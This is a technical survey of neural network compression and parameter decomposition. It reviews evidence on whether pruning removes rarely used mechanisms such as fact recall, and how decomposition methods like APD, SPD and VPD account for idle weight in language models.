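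The success of LoRA shows that a model can learn many new tasks through a low-rank change to its weights. It doesn't show that the pretrained matrix W₀ has low rank or that any of it is unused, since the adapted model computes with W₀ + BA and may need all of W₀. For example, a task that the pretrained model already performs perfectly requires no change, but the model may still use all its weights for it.

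Intrinsic dimension measures how simple a change to the weights is without considering each matrix separately. The weights are written as θ = θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with k columns, and training adjusts only the k numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest k at which training reaches a set share, often 90%, of the performance of full training. In the two-weight network y = (w₁ + w₂)x, changing the slope from 2 to 5 has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because almost any line through the starting point (3, −1) crosses the line w₁ + w₂ = 5.

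A low intrinsic dimension implies a kind of degeneracy. A random k-dimensional slice through a space of N dimensions will usually miss the good solutions unless they form a set of about N − k dimensions or more. The weights can therefore move in most directions without changing the score on the new task, but those directions may matter for everything else the model does. Adewuyi and colleagues, for example, estimated that about 44 directions affected a small Qwen model's answers on a sorting task, but that estimate applies only to sorting.

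Fine-tuning updates can also be highly redundant entry by entry. DARE ("drop and rescale") takes the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, sets a random share p of its entries to zero, and divides the rest by 1 − p. The fine-tuned model often still works with p = 0.9 or more. Rescaling keeps each neuron's expected output the same, but dropping entries adds a random error with variance p/(1 − p) times the sum of δᵢ²xᵢ², where δᵢ is the change to weight i and xᵢ is its input.

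For p = 0.9 that factor is 9. If the terms δᵢxᵢ have random signs, the error is typically three times the update's own contribution to the output. The error can still be harmless when the update is small. For example, if the update's terms are a hundredth the size of those from the pretrained weights, the error is about 3% of the neuron's usual output. Applying the same procedure to the pretrained weights would produce an error three times the size of the output.

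## What is lost when apparently idle weight is removed

Most compression studies evaluate a smaller network by an average, such as its perplexity on a test text or its accuracy on a benchmark. An average can hide severe damage on a few inputs. Suppose a language model uses a mechanism on one input in 100,000, and removing it raises the cross-entropy on that input by 5 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). The mean loss rises by 0.00005 nats, but the probability of the right token on the affected input might fall from 0.9 to 0.006.

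Nearly every compression study accepts a far larger increase in loss than that. Deleting half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B with Wanda raised cross-entropy by 0.24, as much as losing 4,800 such mechanisms would. Even a 1% rise in perplexity is equivalent to losing about 200. KL divergence has the same problem because it is also an average. There is also a 37% chance that the model never uses the mechanism on a test text of 100,000 tokens.

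The same averaging affects which weights a method deletes. Optimal Brain Damage scores a weight by the curvature of the mean loss, so a weight that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one input in 100,000 gets about the same score as a weight that lowers it by 0.00005 nats on every input. A pruning method that works as intended would therefore delete mechanisms that few inputs use early on. Researchers have to look at particular inputs and tasks to find out whether this happens in real networks.

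### Images that pruned classifiers get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times at each of several sparsities, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether pruning changed the class's accuracy by more or less than it changed overall accuracy. They also flagged every test image on which the 30 pruned networks' most common answer differed from the 30 intact networks' most common answer.

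| Network | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images flagged (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 76.68 | – | – |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% deleted | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% deleted | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% deleted | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% deleted | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the networks' most common answer changed on 10% of the images. The results at low sparsity are less convincing. Hooker and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.05, at which about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear to be affected by chance alone. Rounding weights to 16 bits barely alters a network, yet it changed the most common answer on about 2,000 images. Similar counts for other compressed networks therefore probably reflect chance differences between two groups of 30 networks.

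The flagged images were already hard for intact networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. Of the flagged images, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label and 44% required telling apart very similar classes, compared with 9% of the other images in each case. A small disturbance anywhere in the network can change the answer on borderline images like these, so the changed answers don't show that pruning removed a rare mechanism. The researchers also pruned the networks during training, so the experiment compares what sparse and dense networks learn, not what a finished network loses when weights are removed.

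### Recalling facts and learning from context

Facts are better candidates for rare mechanisms, because a model needs any particular fact for very few inputs. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared fact recall with in-context learning, the ability to use information given in the prompt. They pruned two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, using SparseGPT without retraining. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the intact models'.

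| Task | Where the answer comes from | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Weights | 30% |
| Questions from the WebQuestions set | Weights | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | Prompt or weights | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a source text | Prompt or weights | 60% |
| Questions with a source text that gives a made-up answer | Prompt | 70% |
| Sorting lists of numbers by a linear rule or small neural network | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
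| Sorting lists of numbers by a decision tree | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

In the sorting tasks, the prompt contained 32 lists of four whole numbers, each labelled by a randomly chosen rule, and the model had to label another list. Making the linear task much harder didn't change the result, so the pruned models weren't succeeding just because the tasks were easy.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of weights needed for facts grows with the number of facts, whereas many kinds of in-context learning may share one small set of weights. They saw the same pattern in smaller models trained in the ordinary way. On questions without a source, OPT-13B lost more than 5% of OPT-30B's accuracy, but with a source, even the 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5%. This links recall to model size, but it doesn't show that each fact has its own weights, since pruning could also damage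 a retrieval process that all facts share.

Facts may also be fragile because they follow no pattern, whether or not they are rare. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) describes GPT-2 models trained on number sequences that either followed short arithmetic rules or were random. Each model was trained on only one kind, so the random sequences were not rare for the models that learned them. As the weights were rounded more coarsely, the random sequences were still lost before the rule-based ones. Material without a pattern therefore seems to need more precise weights.

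Later work on models that write out long reasoning before they answer partly supports the earlier finding that pruning loses facts. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, used SparseGPT to prune one such model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The fact questions came without a source text and required combining several facts. The score for these questions gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

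| Weights deleted | Fact questions | Competition mathematics | Formal logic | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.8 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 21.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 13.8 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 12.8 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Fact recall dropped first, when between 30% and 40% of the weights had been removed. But each figure comes from a single run. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights showed no early drop, and it had answered few of the questions correctly even before pruning.

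von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, a comparison of compression methods on more than 40 datasets, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. After Wanda deleted half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Part of the difference comes from guessing. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. That is 66% of the original score but only 43% of the original advantage over guessing. On GSM8K, school mathematics problems with no options to choose from, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, so the model kept 25%. Reasoning still suffered more, but by less than the headline figures suggest. MMLU also tests recognition rather than recall, so this result is compatible with an early loss of recall.

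### Other languages and safety

Von Rad and colleagues found that compression caused no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text. Those languages should suffer most if compression mainly removes rarely used mechanisms. In the model pruned with Wanda, accuracy on a version of MMLU in 14 languages fell from 56.0% to 40.7%. The model kept 51% of its advantage over guessing, slightly more than it kept in English.

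Rounding LLaMA-3.1-8B's weights to 4 bits with GPTQ left English MMLU accuracy unchanged at 61.4% but lowered accuracy on the multilingual version from 56.0% to 49.3%. Testing only in English would not have revealed this loss. The multilingual loss was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where both scores fell by about a point.

Knowledge scores were also a poor guide to safety. The rounded LLaMA model kept 99.9% of its knowledge score but only 84.4% of its safety score, which measures behavior such as refusing harmful requests. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the share of overall performance a model kept had almost no correlation with the share of safety it kept (−0.04).

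### Removing the flattest parts of a weight matrix

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, 2025) reports the most direct test of the idea of rare mechanisms. The experiment sorts the parts of a weight matrix by curvature and removes the flattest. Each memorised passage makes the loss on that passage curve sharply, but along its own directions in weight space. A direction with curvature 1 on one input in 100,000 and 0 on the rest averages 0.00001, while a direction with curvature 0.01 on every input averages 0.01, a thousand times as much. Sorting by average curvature should therefore put shared mechanisms at the top and memorised text near the bottom.

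The full curvature matrix is too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For one token, let a be the inputs to a weight matrix W, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weights is then gaᵀ. K-FAC treats a and g as statistically independent, so the calculation needs only the average of aaᵀ, called A, and the average of ggᵀ, called G. The edit has four steps:

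1. Compute A and G from about 20 million tokens of text, taking the loss on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions.
2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each pair gives a rank-one component uᵢvⱼᵀ with estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ.
3. Write W as the sum of these components, each multiplied by Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero.

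Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They kept 60% of the total curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. A few components can hold most of the curvature, so this can mean keeping far fewer than 60% of the components. They chose the layers and the threshold by searching for settings that suppressed memorised passages without doing too much other damage.

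To test recitation, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. A second test used historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings. For comparison, they applied BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to delete. All the figures below except perplexity are percentages.

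| Test | Intact model | Flat components removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Facts without a source (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Trivia without a source | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
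| Trivia with a source | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Logical expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Average of 27 hard, mostly reasoning tasks | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |

Removing the flat components harmed recitation most, followed by arithmetic and fact recall, and left most logical reasoning intact. In one school problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the intact one but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall dropped more for less common kinds of fact. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. The ranking of fact types by how common they are is only approximate, because it came from an older OLMo model with different training data.

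The curvature edit damaged arithmetic and recall far more than BalancedSubnet did, although both edits raised perplexity by similar amounts. If these abilities failed merely because they are the first to go when a model gets worse, the two edits should have harmed them about equally. The flat components therefore seem to matter especially for arithmetic and recall.

Removing these weights raised cross-entropy by 0.18, so they were not idle by the usual average. At the input to one feed-forward layer, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, so they are not used only for memorised text. Removing small singular values, with settings chosen by a similar search, suppressed recitation about as well, to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the passages, which might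 resurface after further training. They leave open whether the edited model had lost memorised sums or a precise, narrowly used way of calculating.

A further experiment used an image classifier trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. It could learn these labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it gave the wrong training label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The removed weight had therefore lowered average accuracy on new images, but it had also determined the classifier's answers on most of the mislabelled training images.

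Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, applied the same idea to small networks, where they could compute each layer's curvature exactly. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 directions of highest curvature in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they added directions, so no cutoff separated photographs from noise.

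The separation also depended on which images Bernstein and colleagues used to measure curvature. In a late layer of a network trained with 10% wrong labels, it was clear when they used only correctly labelled images and weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. They also show, in a simplified linear model of memorisation, that useful features become mixed with memorised noise if the features are too weak, so removing the flattest directions removes both.

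### Damage to shared machinery

Compression also disturbs weights that a model uses all the time, and the model may fail at the hardest tasks first because they leave the least room for error. A 100-step solution succeeds 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% likely to be right, but only 37% of the time if each is 99% likely. Slight damage to a mechanism used at every step could therefore ruin long problems while barely affecting short ones. This fits the pruned R1-Distill-Llama model, which failed at competition mathematics well before it failed at the easier logic tasks.

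Pruned reasoning models also have trouble finishing their answers. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave pruned versions of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model difficult mathematics problems that the intact model had solved. Raising sparsity from 50% to 60% increased the share of unfinished answers from 3.8% to 16.8%, but the share of finished, wrong answers only from 4.5% to 5.4%. Of the unfinished answers at 60% sparsity, 41% already contained the correct result, typically about an eighth of the way through, but the models kept checking and repeating themselves. On another set of problems, a repeated paragraph was followed by another repeated one 33% of the time, compared with 3% in the intact model.

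At 60% sparsity, the pruned model could still recognise where to stop. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it the intact model's reasoning up to the stopping point, it assigned the end marker a probability of more than 0.9. At 70% sparsity, this fell to about 0.04. The failure at 60% thus affects a general process that the model needs on every problem.

Repairing that process recovered only part of the loss. To push the model towards finishing, Nguyen and colleagues added a fixed vector to its activations. In a 14-billion-weight model with 60% of its weights removed, this raised average accuracy on mathematics and programming from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the intact model. Training small additions to the surviving weights helped more on programming, raising accuracy from 37.6% to 51.8%.

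Some of the damage also comes from using the wrong kind of text to choose which weights to remove. von Rad and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune LLaMA-3.1-8B by 50%, once with ordinary web text to choose and adjust the weights and once with mathematics and science questions. Accuracy on GSM8K was 36.9% with the web text and 55% with the questions. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, likewise got much better results by including the model's own written reasoning in the text used for pruning.

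Likewise, when a compressed model fails a factual question, the fact may still be in its weights. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) considers two explanations for such failures: compression erased the knowledge, or the knowledge is still in the weights but no longer reaches the output. Its experiments favour the second.

### Experiments that could separate the two

Removing a rare mechanism should raise the loss steeply on the few inputs that use it, even where the intact model was confident, and leave the loss on other inputs unchanged. Damage to computation that most inputs share should raise the loss slightly on most inputs and change answers mainly where the intact model was unsure. To distinguish the two, researchers could compare inputs on which the intact model was equally confident and see whether those that need rare facts still fail more often.

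Researchers could also add random noise to the intact weights until the average KL divergence matches that of the pruned model. If both versions fail on the same inputs, general damage is the more likely cause. If only the pruned model loses particular facts, the deleted weights probably had a special role in recalling them. The comparison with BalancedSubnet is close to this test, but BalancedSubnet's deletions are trained to preserve performance on ordinary text, so they aren't a neutral form of damage.

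If a pruned model recovers a missing fact after retraining on text that doesn't contain it, the fact must have survived in some form in the remaining weights. Nguyen and colleagues' retraining doesn't meet this condition, because it included worked solutions from an intact 14-billion-weight model, which may have taught the smaller pruned models something new.

For a stronger test, researchers could supply the rare content themselves by training a model on thousands of invented facts of the same form, repeating some more often than others, until it recalls all of them with equal confidence. They could then prune several copies of the model, each time including a different small group of these facts in the text used to choose which weights to remove. If each copy keeps the facts in its own group and loses the others, pruning must be deleting weights needed to recall particular facts. If all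 copies lose the same facts, or lose recall in general, pruning is damaging something the facts share.

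## How parameter decomposition handles weight that no mechanism uses

Compression studies delete weights and then look for damage, whereas parameter decomposition first tries to identify the mechanisms in a trained network's weights. Any weight that belongs to no mechanism is left over.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for the parts of a parameter decomposition. The parts must add up to the network's weights, so that they describe this network and not a different one with the same behaviour. As few parts as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each part should also be simple, since otherwise the whole network could count as a single part.

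Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism. The mechanism's weights may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one vector in weight space. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and on no others.

The first condition requires the parts to add up to all of the network's weights, so weight that no mechanism uses still has to go into some part.

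### Places for idle weight

Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ + 5x₂, and x₂ is zero on the whole reference distribution, so the weight of 5 is idle. A decomposition can keep the weights (2, 5) together as one part or split them into (2, 0) and (0, 5). Either way, the parts add up to the original weights, and at most one part is needed for any reference input. The idle 5 is in a useful part if the weights stay together, and in a part that is never needed if they are split.

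Bushnaq and colleagues describe how a part that no input needs can also make a worthless decomposition look valid. For every training input, one could invent a set of weights that gives the right output on that input but has nothing to do with how the network computes it. One could then add a last part, equal to the network's weights minus the sum of all the invented ones, and declare that no input needs it. The parts would add up exactly to the network's weights, and each input would need only one, but the decomposition would just be a lookup table of the training data.

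To rule this out, they require that no combination of the parts not needed for an input changes the output, whether each part is present, absent or partly present. Idle weight meets this requirement, but the lookup table doesn't, because adding a second invented part to the right one changes the output.

### Full-size parts

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method that Braun and colleagues introduced, gives each part as many numbers as the network has weights. Three losses train the parts:

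- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the sum of the parts and the network's weights.
- The minimality loss compares outputs. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes, adds up only the parts with the largest contributions, and penalises any difference between this reduced network's output and the original's.
- The simplicity loss raises the singular values of the chosen parts to a power below 1 and adds them up, which favours parts of low rank.

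APD has no separate place for idle weight, but its simplicity loss favors keeping that weight out of useful parts, because the loss covers only the parts chosen for the current input. In the example, moving the 5 into a part that APD never chooses changes the useful part from (2, 5) to (2, 0). This lowers the loss, because the part's singular value falls from about 5.4 to 2.

Braun and colleagues used APD to recover the known mechanisms of three toy models, but the method is impractical for real models. Splitting a network of 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would take 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) adds that the user must say in advance how many parts an input needs, which nobody knows for a real model, and that gradients are often a poor guide to what a part contributes. APD also compares only two settings, all the parts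 together and the chosen parts alone. It doesn't test mixtures of needed and unneeded parts, which would expose a lookup table.

### Rank-one parts and random removal

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), their replacement for APD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each subcomponent responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, the directions of different subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, and the number of subcomponents, C, may exceed the rank of the matrix. SPD can therefore separate mechanisms in superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, causing some interference between them.

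For each input, a small neural network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent, a number from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that removing any of the subcomponent would change the output, and 0 means that all or any of it can go. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask equals r and can take any value. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, it is 0.7.

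SPD keeps APD's faithfulness loss and adds two reconstruction losses, which compare the masked network's output with the original's. One masks all matrices at once, and the other masks one layer at a time. These losses alone would allow g = 1 for every subcomponent on every input, so an importance loss, Σ|g|ᵖ, pushes the predicted values of g down.

Under random masking, a subcomponent that is never important is sometimes almost fully present and sometimes almost absent, so any influence it had on the output would raise the reconstruction loss. Goodfire, where SPD's authors now work, reports that when SPD had 20 subcomponents available for a toy model that needs five, it shrank the other 15 to about zero.

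All the weights decomposed in that toy model had a use. When some weights are idle, the reconstruction losses no longer push the spare subcomponents to zero, because idle weights don't change the output under any mask. The faithfulness loss still requires the subcomponents to include those weights.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, show the result in a similar toy model with five inputs. They ran SPD with only one input active throughout, so the first matrix's weights on the other four inputs were idle. SPD produced many "dead" subcomponents, meaning subcomponents that are never important. These subcomponents had non-zero weights on all the inputs except the active one.

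### A residual that must always be removable

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026, provides a separate place for weight that the subcomponents leave out. For each matrix it defines a residual,

Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

which can have any rank. The subcomponents and the residual add up exactly to W throughout training. VPD fixes the residual's causal importance at zero, so its mask may take any value from 0 to 1, and training penalises any effect this has on the output.

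The method has five loss terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original under the most harmful masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Causal importance, Σ\|g\|ᵖ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
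| Residual size | Mean squared entry of the residual | 10⁷ |

The adversarial loss replaces the random r with values that gradient ascent chooses to do the most damage. Random masks show the average effect of removing unimportant subcomponents, which can be small even if a few combinations are very harmful. (Longer searches than those used in training still find such combinations.)

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at the start and 0.40 at the end, so training pushes small values toward zero more strongly as it proceeds.

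The frequency term discourages VPD from packing unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent. Ignoring the coefficient, a subcomponent that is important at s positions in a batch adds a penalty of s·log₂(1 + s). For one subcomponent important at 1,000 positions, the penalty is 9,967. Splitting its mechanisms into two subcomponents important at 500 positions each reduces the total to 8,969.

These coefficients imply a tolerance for small effects. The penalty for marking a subcomponent as important is about 0.0003 nats at that position if it is marked at only one position in a batch, and about 0.0017 nats per position if it is marked at every one. VPD is therefore unlikely to mark a subcomponent whose removal raises the KL divergence by much less than that. This is only a rough guide, because the masks change many subcomponents at once. Many effects below the tolerance could also add up to a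 large one.

The published dimensions of the network that predicts the importances imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model under study, so it could in principle perform some of the model's computation by switching subcomponents on and off at the right moments. The masks guard against this because the predictor sets only a lower limit for each mask, and r can bring back anything the predictor has switched off.

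### Counting the parts of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their four-layer language model of 67 million weights. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers, which hold 28 million weights, and left out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were alive at the end of training, meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one in a million. On average, 205 were important at each position in a text.

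Every layer has six matrices, each with 768 rows or 768 columns, so their ranks add up to at most 6 × 768 = 4,608. A sum of rank-one matrices can't have a higher rank than its number of terms, so the number of living subcomponents limits how much of this rank they can cover.

| Layer | Subcomponents available | Alive | Largest possible share of rank | Important per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
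| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 80% | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 42% | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 75% | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 54% | 205.0 |

The shares are upper limits because subcomponents can overlap. If two subcomponents in the same matrix respond to the same input direction, their sum has only rank one.

In layer 1, the query matrix has 15 living subcomponents, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226 and the output matrix 97. The two feed-forward matrices have the remaining 462 between them. If the living subcomponents are enough, the layer's queries depend on at most 15 of the 768 directions in its input.

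A given share of a matrix's rank corresponds to a larger share of its weights. By the formula r(m + n − r), given earlier for low-rank matrices, the living subcomponents of layer 1 account for at most 31% of its degrees of freedom. At least 69% would then be unused, but only if the model works without the dead subcomponents and the residual.

The share of subcomponents that are dead depends mainly on how many the researchers provide, so the count of 28,940 dead subcomponents does not measure idle weight. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, the number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, so nearly all the extra ones were dead.

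The number of living subcomponents depends on how "living" is defined. The main run has 9,972 under one definition. Under another, which requires a subcomponent to be active at least once in a million tokens, the counts are 6,500 to 7,000, including for a run of the same size as the main one. With these lower counts, the living subcomponents would cover at most 35% to 38% of the rank instead of 54%.

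### How well the parts reproduce the model

The next table gives the loss on new text without the residual. The last column gives the percentage of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains of the subcomponents | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with residual | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
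| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Permanently deleting the residual raises the loss by only about 0.01. Because the loss falls very slowly late in training, this small increase cancels the improvement from the last 18% of the training computation. The residual is therefore idle by the standards of pruning studies, but not when compared with what the final stage of training achieved.

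The residual's small effect is also weak evidence about what it contains. Its entries have a root mean square of 0.0015, and random noise of that size left the benchmark scores of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged. A residual this small might therefore have little effect whatever its structure.

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together the unimportant ones reduce the loss by about 0.22 nats. With random masks, about half of each unimportant subcomponent remains on average, and the loss falls between these two values.

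This damage is similar to the 0.24 nats from deleting half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B with Wanda. VPD keeps far less at any one position, about 205 subcomponents compared with a total rank of 18,432. But it selects a new set at every position, while Wanda deletes the same weights for all inputs.

### Where the idle weight probably sits

Idle weight can be in the residual, in dead subcomponents or inside live ones. It adds the least to VPD's losses in dead subcomponents, because a dead subcomponent adds practically nothing to the importance and frequency terms. If its weight is truly idle, it adds nothing to the reconstruction terms either.

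By comparison, leaving idle weight in the residual adds a lot to the loss. Suppose each weight contained an idle remainder of about 0.004, the earlier estimate of what might survive from the model's random starting values. Leaving this in the residual would add 10⁷ × 0.004² = 160 to the loss. The total loss at the end of training was 24.62. The residual contributed about 24 of that, and its mean squared entry was 2.4 × 10⁻⁶.

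The living subcomponents of layer 1 cover at most 18% of the layer's rank, so they can't have absorbed all of its idle weight. Most of that weight, measured by squared size, must be in dead subcomponents. This is an inference from the losses and the rank count, and it assumes that the matrices have substantial weight outside the living directions, which would be false if weight decay had shrunk the idle weights almost to nothing. Adding up the dead subcomponents in each matrix and measuring the size of the sum would show how much weight they hold.

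The query and key matrices are a partial exception. VPD gave each of them only 512 subcomponents, although their rank can be as high as 768. If they have full rank, at least 256 directions must remain in the residual. But these directions can be very weak. In a square matrix of random numbers, the smallest third of the singular values accounts for only about 3% of the sum of the squared entries.

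Living subcomponents may also contain idle weight. In the example with weights 2 and 5, the unsplit part (2, 5) has rank one, and splitting it would not lower any term in VPD's loss. More generally, a living subcomponent's input direction v can include a component along which the activations never vary. So if the model can do without everything else, the living subcomponents set an upper limit on how much weight it needs.

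### Whether the dead subcomponents can go

The direct test would be to delete all 28,940 dead subcomponents and the residual, keep the 9,972 living ones fully on for every input, and measure the KL divergence from the original model. There seems to be no published result of this test for VPD. The loss of 2.94 comes from removing the dead subcomponents together with every living one that is unimportant at a given position, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the dead ones.

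If the loss stayed near 2.72, the network could do without at least 46% of its total rank on ordinary text, and 82% in layer 1. If the loss rose to nearly 2.94, the dead subcomponents would be making many weak contributions that add up. To test whether VPD finds unused directions better than simpler methods do, researchers could also truncate every matrix to the same rank with SVD-LLM and compare the losses.

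In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) ran a similar test on a much smaller model. They used SPD on a two-layer attention model trained on a single copying task, in which a special token appears twice in a sequence and the model must repeat what followed it the first time. The model's six query, key and value matrices have a total rank of at most 96, but only 16 subcomponents were ever important, 11 of them in the second layer's value matrix. Christensen and Smith then multiplied every subcomponent by its causal importance, which completely removes those that are never important. The KL divergence from the original outputs was only about 0.0001.

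Removing the weights changed the first layer's attention pattern by an average KL divergence of 0.385, even though they did nothing for the output being tested. Christensen and Smith trained and tested the model only on the last token of each sequence, so attention at most other positions did not affect the result.

A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that deleting the least effective 70% of a trained transformer's "virtual weights" raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Virtual weights are connections between learned features, not entries in the model's own matrices, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to ordinary weights.

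Even if the deletion succeeds on average text, it might remove rare mechanisms. A subcomponent that is fully important on one token in ten million counts as dead under the threshold of one in a million, even though it would have been important about 1,300 times in the 13 billion tokens used to train VPD. The test would need to include both ordinary text and inputs that require rare facts.

Dead subcomponents may also contain backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms can do the same job alone, the importance loss favours marking only one as important. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this with a toy model that copies a token using two attention layers. During training, they randomly removed one layer or the other, which forced each to learn the whole task. Their decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, which had equivalents among the weights it treated as unnecessary.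 The model could lose either copy but not both, so calling one of them dead is arbitrary.

### One catch-all for everything off-target

Targeted parameter decomposition, the method of Vigouroux and Sharkey, uses the residual differently. It looks only for the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs needs and puts all the other weight in one full-rank catch-all per matrix:

W′ = Σ mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ + m_Δ(W − Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ).

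On the chosen inputs, an adversary picks the catch-all's mask m_Δ, so the subcomponents must reproduce the outputs without relying on the catch-all. On general text, m_Δ is always 1. The importance loss covers both kinds of text, which pushes any mechanism used only on general text into the catch-all. The method doesn't penalise the catch-all's size, and in the decomposition described next, weight decay also pulls dead subcomponents to zero. Idle weight therefore ends up in the catch-all, mixed with every mechanism used only on other inputs.

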